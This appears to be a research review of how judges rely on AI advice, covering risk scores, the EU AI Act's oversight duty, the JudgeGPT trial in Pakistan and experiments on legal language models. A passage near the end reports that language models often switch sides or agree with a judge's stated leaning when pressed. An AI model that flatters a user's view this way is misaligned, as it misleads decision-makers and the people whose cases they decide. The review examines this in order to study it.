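Explanations are another possible remedy, but when Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments, they found that showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well people and the AI did together. In Schemmer's hotel review experiment, highlighting the influential words helped somewhat. An explanation is most likely to help if it reveals a mistake that the person can check. The PSA printout already lists the nine facts behind the scores, so a judge can notice if one is wrong, but the list doesn't show whether the formula gives those facts too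 much weight for a particular defendant.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, propose giving advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. This could prevent some errors that unnecessary advice would introduce, but the system has to predict the person's mistakes as well as the outcome. It also creates a risk of omission errors, because a judge might take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a simple rule of this kind for when to show the PSA in Dane County, but its benefit was small.

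### The European oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Its high-risk category includes certain uses of AI in criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

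The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties in areas such as criminal justice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. A provider could therefore meet the awareness duty without addressing algorithm aversion or selective adherence. Awareness also does not always change behavior. In the flight simulator, students who had learned about both errors still made them, and the American jurors became more cautious about machine advice but did not change their bail decisions.

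The duty will also be hard to enforce. To show that an official relied too much on a system, someone usually has to know what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody does. In bail cases, a regulator couldn't check whether a judge was wrong to follow advice to detain someone, because of the selective labels problem.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act places the awareness duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider controls how the output looks, but the court controls how many cases a judge hears each day and how long each hearing lasts. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's supporting technical standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention, those standards would have to cover judges' workloads as well as the software, because a judge with three minutes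 per case may know about automation bias and still not have time to check the score.

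## What happens when judges are given a language model?

In the trials of risk scores, judges received a number and a short recommendation. A language model can also explain a statute, find precedents, rewrite a ruling or argue for one side. The largest experiment so far is the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan by Mehmood and colleagues. Districts where more judges had JudgeGPT resolved more cases, but the evidence that it caused the increase is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers did not measure whether the rulings were more often right.

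### How JudgeGPT works

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts have about 1.9 million pending cases. A tool that saves judges time could therefore be very useful there.

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that combines a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a search engine for Pakistani law. The search covers 129,235 documents, of which 943 are statutes and the rest are court opinions. When a judge asks a question:

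1. JudgeGPT turns the question into search terms.
2. A keyword search picks the ten most relevant passages, each up to a few pages long.
3. The model receives these passages along with the question, and writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can click to read the source.

The hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has been given. This should make invented cases less common, and the footnotes make them easier to catch. But the search can still miss the most important precedent, and the model can misread a real case.

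### Who received it

The 1,559 judges in the experiment were about half of Pakistan's trial judges, and all of them had volunteered.

| Judges | What they received | Start |
|---|---|---|
| 487 | JudgeGPT and targeted training | March 2024 |
| 492 | JudgeGPT and targeted training | September 2024 |
| 218 | JudgeGPT and targeted training | February 2025 |
| 180 | JudgeGPT and a generic course on technology and law | February 2025 |
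| 182 | The generic course only | February 2025 |

Both courses had six lectures, homework and a final project. The targeted course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and to check its answers for invented citations.

The full comparison of three groups includes only the 580 judges who started in February 2025. According to the plan that Mehmood and colleagues registered in October 2024, the first 979 volunteers were all due to get the targeted training and were split at random between starting in March and starting in September.

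The judges without JudgeGPT were free to use ChatGPT, and some of them did use AI. In a survey about three months after the course, 55% of those who replied said they used generative AI frequently. The share was about 13 percentage points higher among judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training. But when the researchers included only the targeted group that started in February 2025, the difference was about 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

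### What judges asked for

Judges who received targeted training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who took the generic course. Forty weeks after getting access, the targeted group had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 in the generic group. Some of the difference came from the targeted course's assignments, which required AI. But the gap kept growing long after the course ended, so the assignments can't explain all of it.

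Use of the chatbot later declined. In March 2025, 692 people logged in at least once. By May 2026, that had fallen to 234, out of about 1,500 people with accounts. Judges in Virginia and Travis County also responded less over time to the risk scores they were given, but some Pakistani judges may have stopped logging in because they switched to a newer chatbot.

The researchers used a language model to sort the judges' conversations by task. The table shows the average across 805 judges:

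| Type of request | Share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal question | 40% | Must a plaintiff appear in person to file a family suit? |
| Improving existing text | 17% | Correct the grammar in this order |
| Writing new text | 15% | Draft an order using a particular precedent |
| Finding statutes or cases | 12% | Find a judgment about property whose location is disputed |
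| Deciding a case | 8% | Which of two brothers should win a dispute over a business? |
| Summarizing a document | 4% | Summarize this High Court order |
| Other | 5% | How can I become Chief Justice? |

Mehmood and colleagues also classified the prompts by how much of the thinking judges handed over. In nearly 60% of prompts, the judge asked for information about the law. In about a fifth, the judge had already made the decision and wanted help carrying it out, for example by tidying the wording. In another fifth, which the researchers call substantive delegation, the judge asked the model to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance.

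Targeted training led judges to ask for more editing and summaries and fewer answers to general legal questions. It also increased the share of tasks in which the judge had already decided what the answer should be. These changes probably make mistakes easier to catch, because a judge can see whether a grammar edit has changed the meaning but may not know enough to spot a wrong answer about what the law says.

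But general legal questions were still the most common request, even though 87% of the judges with access had been assigned to the course, which warned against such questions. Like the automation bias training in the flight simulator, the course seems to have reduced the risky behaviour but not eliminated it.

The researchers also can't calculate from the logs how often judges followed the model's good advice or its bad advice. They ran the classifier only on the judges' prompts, not on the model's answers, and nobody recorded what each judge would have decided alone. A judge who asked whether to grant bail might have copied the answer, rejected it, or already planned to do what it recommended.

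### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Judges were assigned individually, but Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district. The researchers therefore calculated each district's exposure by dividing the number of its judges in the March 2024 group by the number working there in 2023. A district with 20 judges, four of whom were in the group, would have an exposure of 20%.

They then checked whether districts with higher exposure had a larger increase in resolved cases in 2024. They estimated that a district would have resolved 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges had been in the March group. At the median exposure of 20%, this comes to 1,848 more cases, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

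This result does not compare the three groups in the experiment. The judges who took the generic course started in February 2025, after the period the statistics cover. The 492 judges who started in September 2024 had JudgeGPT for the last few months of the year, which makes the comparison even less clear.

The bigger problem is that exposure was only partly random. For example, two districts might have 20 judges each. If eight judges volunteer in the first and four of them are assigned to the March group, its exposure is 20%. If two volunteer in the second and one is assigned to that group, its exposure is 5%. The difference comes mostly from the number of volunteers. If courts with many volunteers were also improving for other reasons, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include that improvement. The researchers adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies in each district, but they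 don't report adjusting for the number of volunteers.

They found that exposure was unrelated to districts' caseloads and staffing before the experiment, and that more exposed districts had not already been improving faster. The estimate also stayed positive when they left out any one region. These checks make the result more believable, but another change that began in 2024 could still explain it.

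The number of cases resolved nationwide rose by 50% that year, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million. Even if JudgeGPT had added 1,848 resolved cases in each of the 118 districts, it would explain only about 13% of the rise, so something else clearly changed too. The method removes the average national change, but not any extra change that other causes produced in districts with more volunteers.

There also seems to be an error in the published data. Exposure is a share of judges, so it can't be above 1, but in the summary statistics its average is 1.68 and its maximum is 48. Perhaps the figures for some districts are numbers of judges instead of shares. If the main analysis used the same figures, a few very large districts could have had far too much influence on the result, and the estimate for a typical district might be badly wrong.

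The implied effect on each judge is also suspiciously large. In an appendix, Mehmood and colleagues calculate that a judge with JudgeGPT resolves 38.5 more cases a month, an increase of 33%. But from March to August 2024, people with accounts sent an average of only about 27 prompts a month, including prompts for homework. If JudgeGPT alone explained the increase, each prompt would have led to more than one extra resolved case. The course might have improved judges' work in other ways, or encouraged them to use other AI tools, but an effect this large still seems unlikely.

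The researchers' estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same 33%. They also left out the labour needed to build and maintain the tool, and assumed that courts would employ fewer judges. But JudgeGPT costs only about $6 a month per active user to run, so a much smaller effect could still be worthwhile.

### Were the rulings better?

A court can clear its backlog by deciding cases carelessly, so the researchers also looked at appeals. There were about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases on average. At median exposure, the rate fell by less than 0.2, and the fall was only marginally significant. There was therefore no sign that faster decisions led to more appeals.

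Appeals are a limited measure of quality, though. People may be unable to afford to appeal an unfair ruling, or may appeal a fair one. If a court suddenly resolves more cases, some of the resulting appeals may not come until the following year, so the appeal rate could fall for a while even if the new rulings were no better. The rate at which higher courts overturned the rulings would be more informative, but the researchers expect it to take several years to measure.

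The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the training. Lawyers could not feasibly assess so many, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), so a GPT model compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge on clarity, account of the facts and legal reasoning.

To check the model's grading, two Pakistani lawyers independently compared 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which opinion came first. Leaving out ties, the lawyers' choices matched the model's 70.6% of the time and each other's 73.0% of the time. Guessing would match about 50% of the time. Replacing one lawyer with the model would therefore lower agreement only slightly, but the lawyers themselves disagreed about more than a quarter of these pairs.

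The model rated the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. The difference is about 17 percentage points, and the margin of error is about the same size. In this small sample of 259 judges, being assigned JudgeGPT only weakly predicted using it, and a statistical test that allows for this found no significant effect.

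The opinions may not have been typical either. Judges submitted them as part of their course, so they could have chosen their best work or polished it first. Opinions by judges with JudgeGPT also contained more text that a detection tool classified as AI-generated, and a GPT model might be biased toward writing that resembles its own. The lawyers' ratings make such a bias somewhat less likely, but 90 pairs are too few to rule out a modest one.

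The researchers found no clear change in the length or readability of opinions, or in biased language about women or religion. In an appendix, they warn that giving judges access without targeted training may reduce the quality of their opinions. But the main estimate for that group is positive and very imprecise, so the experiment can't really show whether such access helps or harms.

Even a perfect measure of writing quality would not show whether the right side won. Suppose a judge uses JudgeGPT to check whether a claim was filed too late, and the output wrongly indicates that it was. The judge writes a clear opinion dismissing the claim, and the plaintiff can't afford to appeal. The number of cases resolved, the appeal rate and the quality of the writing would not reveal the error.

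The researchers could have measured correctness by asking experts to decide a sample of cases from the full files, without seeing the judges' rulings, and comparing the two sets of decisions. They could also have given judges invented cases with clear legal answers. Either method would have covered far fewer cases than the court statistics did.

The experiment also can't show whether a model's standalone accuracy predicts how well judges decide with it. The researchers don't report how often JudgeGPT answered legal questions correctly on its own, and they didn't compare judges using more and less accurate models. The Llama 3 test in Dane County did measure the model's accuracy on its own, but no judge saw its answers.

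### How courts elsewhere use language models

Courts in other countries are adopting language models too. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani experiment, describes Brazilian courts building their own generative AI systems and Chinese courts using software to draft judgments. It reports that some court systems have cut processing time by more than 50%, but this figure comes from an IBM case study and measures speed, not whether the judgments were right.

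*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common these tools are among US federal judges. The researchers emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 responded. The questions covered general chatbots such as ChatGPT and legal research products with AI features.

| How often the judge uses AI tools at work | Share of judges |
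|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22% |
| Monthly | 20% |
| Rarely | 20% |
| Never | 38% |

The survey found that more than 60% of judges have used AI, but many of them hardly use it. Only 5% use it daily, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. With 112 responses, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and judges with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six appeals court judges replied, so the survey shows very little about that group.

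Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30% of judges, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Judges used specialist legal products more than general chatbots. As in Pakistan, they seem to use AI mainly to help with their work, not to choose the outcome. But research can affect the outcome if the tool misses a precedent or misdescribes one. The survey didn't cover how often judges found such mistakes or changed their minds because of an AI answer.

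Judges told Amy Cyphert, a law professor, that they worry about invented information, privacy and confidentiality, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 45.5% of judges said that court administrators had not offered them AI training, and another 15.7% weren't sure. When administrators did offer it, three-quarters of judges attended.

Judges may also receive AI-assisted work without using the tools themselves. About 40% reported that other people in their chambers, such as law clerks, used AI for legal research. A fifth of judges formally prohibit AI in chambers, and about a quarter have no official policy. If a clerk asks a chatbot for the relevant precedents and puts the answer in a memo, the judge may rely on the answer without knowing it came from AI.

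## Does evidence from risk scores apply to judges who read a language model's reasoning?

Almost everything researchers know about when judges follow automated advice comes from scores and short recommendations. A language model can write several pages of argument, cite cases and answer objections. The main lesson from risk scores should still hold: an accurate model won't improve decisions if judges follow it in the wrong cases. But the rates at which judges followed risk scores in places like Dane County and Kentucky are a poor guide to how often a judge will accept a persuasive draft ruling.

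### What should carry over

The accuracy formula is the same whether the advice is a three-page draft order or the words "cash bail" on a printout. Judges who read a model's reasoning also still have most of the same reasons not to follow its advice. They sign the ruling, they get the blame if it turns out badly, and they may have aims that nobody mentioned to the model. In Kentucky, a recommendation backed by state law may have reduced that blame, but a chatbot's advice would probably reduce it less. Courts have already sanctioned people for filing AI-written text with invented citations, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. A judge who made the same mistake would have trouble blaming the software.

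Some of the best evidence on people who use language models comes from medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 50 physicians, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). All the physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts then graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had used the model.

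| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual sources | 74% |
| Physicians with their usual sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The two-point difference between the groups of physicians could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4's score when working alone suggested a much larger improvement. The advice also made little difference in Dane County, but there the tool alone did no better than the judge.

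*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not measure why. The physicians may have stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, which would mean a low *f1*. They may also have asked GPT-4 poor questions and never received the good advice. That second problem has no real equivalent with a risk score such as the PSA, which gives the same result whoever runs it.

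GPT-4 is far behind today's models, but its accuracy did not limit the physicians' scores, since those who had access to it scored 16 points below what it scored alone. Later trials have been more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage patients, which often have no clear right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher on the experts' grading scheme than those without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that people benefit more when they are trained or use a system designed for collaboration.

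In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The gains shrank sharply when the model's answers were biased, and having the model reason for longer did not restore them. If law is similar, new judges would benefit most from a language model but would also be the most likely to adopt its mistakes.

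### An experiment with court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing AI assistance in a court. A default judgment is a ruling for the person who sued, made because the other side never responded. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only about 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff have to find any defects in the claim themselves. They spend about four minutes on each case on average.

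The researchers worked with the court to build an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it:

1. searches the case file for relevant pages;
2. picks out quotes and tables, and keeps only those that a separate check can find in the original file;
3. recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation linked to the quotes.

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half had the assistant. Research assistants made the answer key by reviewing each case three times and taking the majority view.

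| Requirement | Assistant alone | Students alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment recent enough to sue over | 87% | 78% | 88% |
| Evidence supports the balance owed | 94% | 86% | 95% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 89% | 85% | 92% |
| Evidence shows who has owned the debt | 92% | 88% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 96% | 95% | 98% |
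| Valid sworn declaration | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 93% | 90% | 91% |

On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster. They did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance.

The assistant's standalone accuracy predicted the gains fairly well here. Students gained most on the two requirements where it beat unaided students by the widest margin, and little where it beat them by only a point. The exception is the requirement in the last row, where the assistant was three points more accurate than students but its help raised their accuracy by less than one point.

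Accuracy changed only slightly, but the kinds of error changed more. The published rates imply that unaided students found 11 of the 18 claims with this defect and wrongly rejected about 13 valid ones, while students with the assistant found 17 and wrongly rejected about 18. A court that worries mainly about people losing money over defective claims might consider this shift one of the assistant's most useful effects.

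Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that unaided students had answered correctly. Worledge and colleagues found that the assistant helped students avoid more errors than it introduced.

The students may have done better than the physicians because the assistant gave them one answer per requirement, with quotes showing where to check it, and they didn't have to think of good questions to ask. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because no group received the same recommendations without the quotes.

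The study also differs from most judging. The requirements were mainly factual, so a student could open the file and see the payment date. The participants were not judges, and they had more time than the court's staff. Court staff may also differ from the participants in how readily they grant requests. In one sample, the court had granted all 92 default judgment requests, though six had defects serious enough to reject. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should give a better idea of what happens when the assistant is in daily use.

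### When the model has read the whole file

A judge who overrides the PSA may know something that its nine facts leave out. This possibility is a weaker reason to override a language model that has read the police affidavit, the lawyers' submissions and every other document the judge has. The judge may still have learned something at the hearing, but has much less extra information than when using the PSA.

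Reading the same police officer's account as the judge could improve a language model's advice, but it could also make the model wrong about the same cases as the judge. If the account leaves out that a witness withdrew her statement, it will mislead them both. The PSA doesn't use the officer's account, so it can't make that mistake. A language model might therefore be more accurate than the PSA but correct fewer of the judge's errors.

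On at least one legal task, models seem to infer much more than people do from the same text. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked practising lawyers and language models to work out what it had been. The lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%.

The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was a normal one for that kind of deal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Knowing about this weakness helps a judge decide when to override a model only if the judge is more accurate than the model in the unusual cases, and the models still beat every human group in those cases.

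### Do written reasons help judges reject wrong answers?

A judge can examine the reasons a language model gives. If its draft ruling dismisses a claim because the plaintiff filed it in June, but the stamp on the claim is from March, the judge can see the mistake and reject the draft. A bare recommendation to dismiss would not show the judge that the model had the date wrong.

But reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations increased people's reliance on incorrect recommendations. Some explanations were free-form text, and others showed which parts of the input had influenced the model. Explanations worked better when they pointed people to evidence they could use to check the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations in medicine do not consistently reduce automation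 bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

The effect of reading a model's reasoning probably depends on whether the judge can check the reasons quickly. A judge can easily verify "The last payment was on 4 December 2022" when it comes with a link to the relevant page. "The equities favour enforcement" may sound wise, but it cites no fact that the judge could look up.

An experiment by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) fits this pattern. The researchers gave 206 law students help reading legal complaints. When AI highlighted passages in the original text, students finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

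A judge can also check every reason and still not learn why the model reached its answer because, as Posner argued in the lecture, the stated reasons may not be what produced it. This matters if the model leans towards one side. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about what counts as reasonable in law, and found that the models' answers tended to be more favourable to governments and corporations. A judge who reads a sensible draft in favour of a company can't tell from it whether the model would have produced an equally sensible draft for the customer.

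Human judges' written reasons may not be their real ones either. But a judge's colleagues and the lawyers who appear in court may know that judge's habits after a few years. If a court changes its model every few months, people have little time to learn how each new one behaves.

Stated confidence could help if it rose and fell with accuracy, as it did in Li and Steyvers' experiment with coloured dots. Legal chatbots' confidence doesn't always track their accuracy. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they were wrong but highly confident. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI's average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10, though it often applied rules from before the law changed. A judge who relied on such ratings would have little warning of the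 mistakes.

### The time it takes to find a false citation

A judge can check the nine facts on a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout against the criminal record. A language model's draft ruling is probably harder to check, because it may rest on a dozen precedents, any of which might be invented, out of date or about a different issue.

Suppose a draft cites ten cases, one of which doesn't support the point it is cited for, and each takes five minutes to read. Checking them all takes 50 minutes. A judge who checks three at random has a 30% chance of finding the bad one. If the citations look professional and the first three are fine, the judge will probably stop there.

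*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This suggests that judges will follow a language model's wrong advice most often on the questions where they need help, such as those in an unfamiliar area of law. A risk score, by contrast, takes about the same amount of work to check in every case.

Experience with false citations may make people more careful. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about how thoroughly they checked citations. Students who had found invented citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But the thorough checking may have come first, because a student who checks more citations will find more fakes. The students also rated themselves, and most people who skip a check don't like to admit it.

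Software can do some of this checking. The Los Angeles assistant discards any quote that it can't find in the file, which prevents invented quotes but not a misleading choice of real ones. A false statement about what a precedent means is harder to screen out, because it may misinterpret words that are quoted accurately.

### What counts as a right answer?

Legal answers are harder to check than bail predictions, which is partly why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk assessment. Even testing a language model's accuracy on its own may therefore depend on a disputed idea of good judging.

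For example, in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had done the experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried without success to make the model decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, attributes the model's tendency to follow precedent to its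 architecture. That goes too far, because a prompt they didn't try might have worked.

GPT-4o was more accurate than the judges if the right answer is whatever precedent requires. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* summarises the finding as showing a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. But in a passage that Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote, Posner and Saran write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. The experiment shows how GPT-4o decided, but measuring its accuracy requires choosing between these views.

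It also can't show what a judge would do after reading GPT-4o's opinion. In an invented version of the case where precedent supports the conviction, suppose that unaided judges uphold it for 80% of unsympathetic defendants and 50% of sympathetic ones. The model recommends upholding it every time. The table shows what happens if judges switch in half of their disagreements with the model, either for everyone or only when they dislike the defendant:

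| | Unsympathetic defendant | Sympathetic defendant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Judges switch equally often for both | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Judges switch only for the unsympathetic defendant | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

A model that ignores sympathy could therefore make sympathy matter more in the final decisions. The last row is an example of selective adherence, which the Dutch experiment on teachers found with simple predictions. A written opinion might make selective adherence worse, because it gives a judge respectable legal reasons for a conclusion the judge already favored.

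Researchers can avoid part of the problem by choosing questions that have answers. In his lecture, Posner described another experiment on which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. Human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules without error. Arbel and Hoffman created an answer key by hiding terms whose wording they already knew.

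*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* instead compared models' sentences in two fictional criminal cases with the average sentence given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less than the judges'. But using an average as the benchmark makes any unusual sentence look like an error, even one that a judge chose for a good reason.

Leading models disagree almost completely on some questions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract when a better offer comes along and the person breaking it can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Lawyers have argued about this question for decades, so an accuracy score for either model would mostly reflect the examiner's own view. Two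 judges using different models might get opposite advice about the same dispute and each find it well argued.

### The answer can depend on the question

Court staff enter the same nine facts into the PSA regardless of what the judge thinks of the defendant. A judge using a chatbot decides what to ask, what to leave out and whether to dispute the reply. One federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Another judge might have described the digging first, or mentioned that the insurer had called the claim absurd, and perhaps received a different answer.

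Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how far models bend. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each of 20 model set-ups first decided the cases from the facts and the legal question alone. The researchers then presented an argument for the opposite side. In one version, the model saw only the argument. In another, it also saw its own first answer, as it would if a judge replied with an objection. The table shows how often some of the models changed sides:

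| Model | Saw only the opposing argument | Also saw its own first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% |

(The figures are for the versions with more reasoning switched on.)

A judge who already leans one way might type in the reasons for that view and ask for comments. Some of these models would often agree. The judge might take this as a second opinion, although the model would have disagreed if the question had been neutral. This lowers the disagreement rate in the formula, and so reduces the number of the judge's mistakes that the model can correct. A standalone test with neutral questions would not measure this effect.

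Suttle and Lillis also tested how models decide cases after reading arguments for both sides. Four models of differing ability acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, and the 20 set-ups decided cases after reading one argument for each party. The advocates were assigned sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The researchers measured persuadability as the distance from that 50%, so an advocate that wins 75% of its cases against another gives a score of 0.25.

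Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on which model judged. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time.

A model can score low on persuadability and still be unreliable. One small version of GPT-5 was among the least persuadable, but it changed its decision 58% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments. It seems to have been choosing roughly at random. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still changed its decision in 11% of cases.

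Decision-makers should be somewhat persuadable, because parties have a right to one whose mind they might change. The experiment can't show how much persuadability is too much, since these cases have no agreed answer. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was stronger in only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did. The models found GPT-4o the least convincing, but neither graduate rated it lowest.

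A model's usefulness to a judge depends partly on whether the same things influence both of them. If both accept a skilled lawyer's bad argument, the model's agreement will make the judge more confident but no more accurate. If the model responds to different features, and there is weak evidence of this in the graduates' ratings, it may catch some of the judge's mistakes but also introduce some of its own.

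A court can limit these problems by controlling the questions put to the model. The Los Angeles assistant used fixed questions that lawyers had tested in advance. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue more generally in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that screen design affects how judges use a model's text. A court could, for example, have the software put each question in neutral terms and show the best argument for each party. This would make a standalone test more informative, because it would use the same questions that judges later ask.

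### The missing experiment

In early 2026, Los Angeles began a pilot in which about six civil judges use a tool called Learned Hand to summarise motions and draft tentative rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The judges must review and edit each draft before issuing it. The pilot may show whether the judges find the tool useful, but six are too few to show whether judges notice when a draft is wrong.

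Searches found no experiment that gave judges or practising lawyers a model's proposed ruling, right in some cases and wrong in others. Trials with law students come closest. Besides the default judgment study, Worledge and colleagues describe a trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in which 59 students did legal drafting with or without GPT-4. The model saved a lot of time but had little or no effect on the quality of the work. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan included many judges but did not assess whether their rulings were correct.

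A suitable experiment would not need a court's live cases. It could work like this:

1. **Choose questions with a defensible answer.** These might include whether a claim was filed in time or whether a later case overruled a precedent. Several experts would decide each one from the full file without seeing the model's answer, and the researchers would drop any on which they disagreed.
2. **Collect the model's real mistakes.** The researchers would have the model draft a ruling for each file and select some that are right and some that are wrong. Errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.
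3. **Randomize what each judge sees.** For any given file, a judge would get no draft, only the proposed outcome, the outcome with reasons, or the outcome with reasons and links to the sources. Comparing the second and third conditions would show whether fluent reasoning makes judges more likely to accept wrong answers. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether the links help.
4. **Record accuracy and time.** A faster wrong ruling is not an improvement, and a draft that takes an hour to check may not be one either.

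Suppose 120 judges each decide ten files. That gives 300 decisions in each condition, enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about six points if judges are usually right 80% of the time. If half of the drafts are wrong, each condition has only 150 decisions on wrong drafts, and the smallest detectable difference rises to about nine points. Both figures would be somewhat larger in practice, because decisions by the same judge tend to be alike.

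The researchers would also have to adjust for including a larger share of wrong drafts than judges would ordinarily see. Suppose a correct draft raises judges' accuracy by ten points and a wrong one lowers it by 30. With equal numbers of each, judges in the experiment would do ten points worse on average. But if the model is right 90% of the time in ordinary use, its drafts would raise accuracy by six points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30).

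Some of the judges could give a provisional answer before seeing the model's draft. This would allow two measures described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The switch fraction is essentially the follow rate, while the weight of advice also captures partial changes. For example, a judge who first chooses a 12-month sentence, sees a draft proposing 24 months and settles on 15 has moved a quarter of the way towards the draft. The other judges should see the draft straight away, as they probably would in practice, because deciding first may change how people use it.

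To learn whether a model's accuracy on its own predicts how well judges decide with its help, the researchers would need to repeat all this with several models. If they compared only two, judges might do better with one for reasons other than its accuracy, such as shorter drafts or mistakes that are easier to spot. With six or eight, the researchers could rank the models by how accurate they are on their own and by how well judges decide with them, then see how closely the two rankings match.
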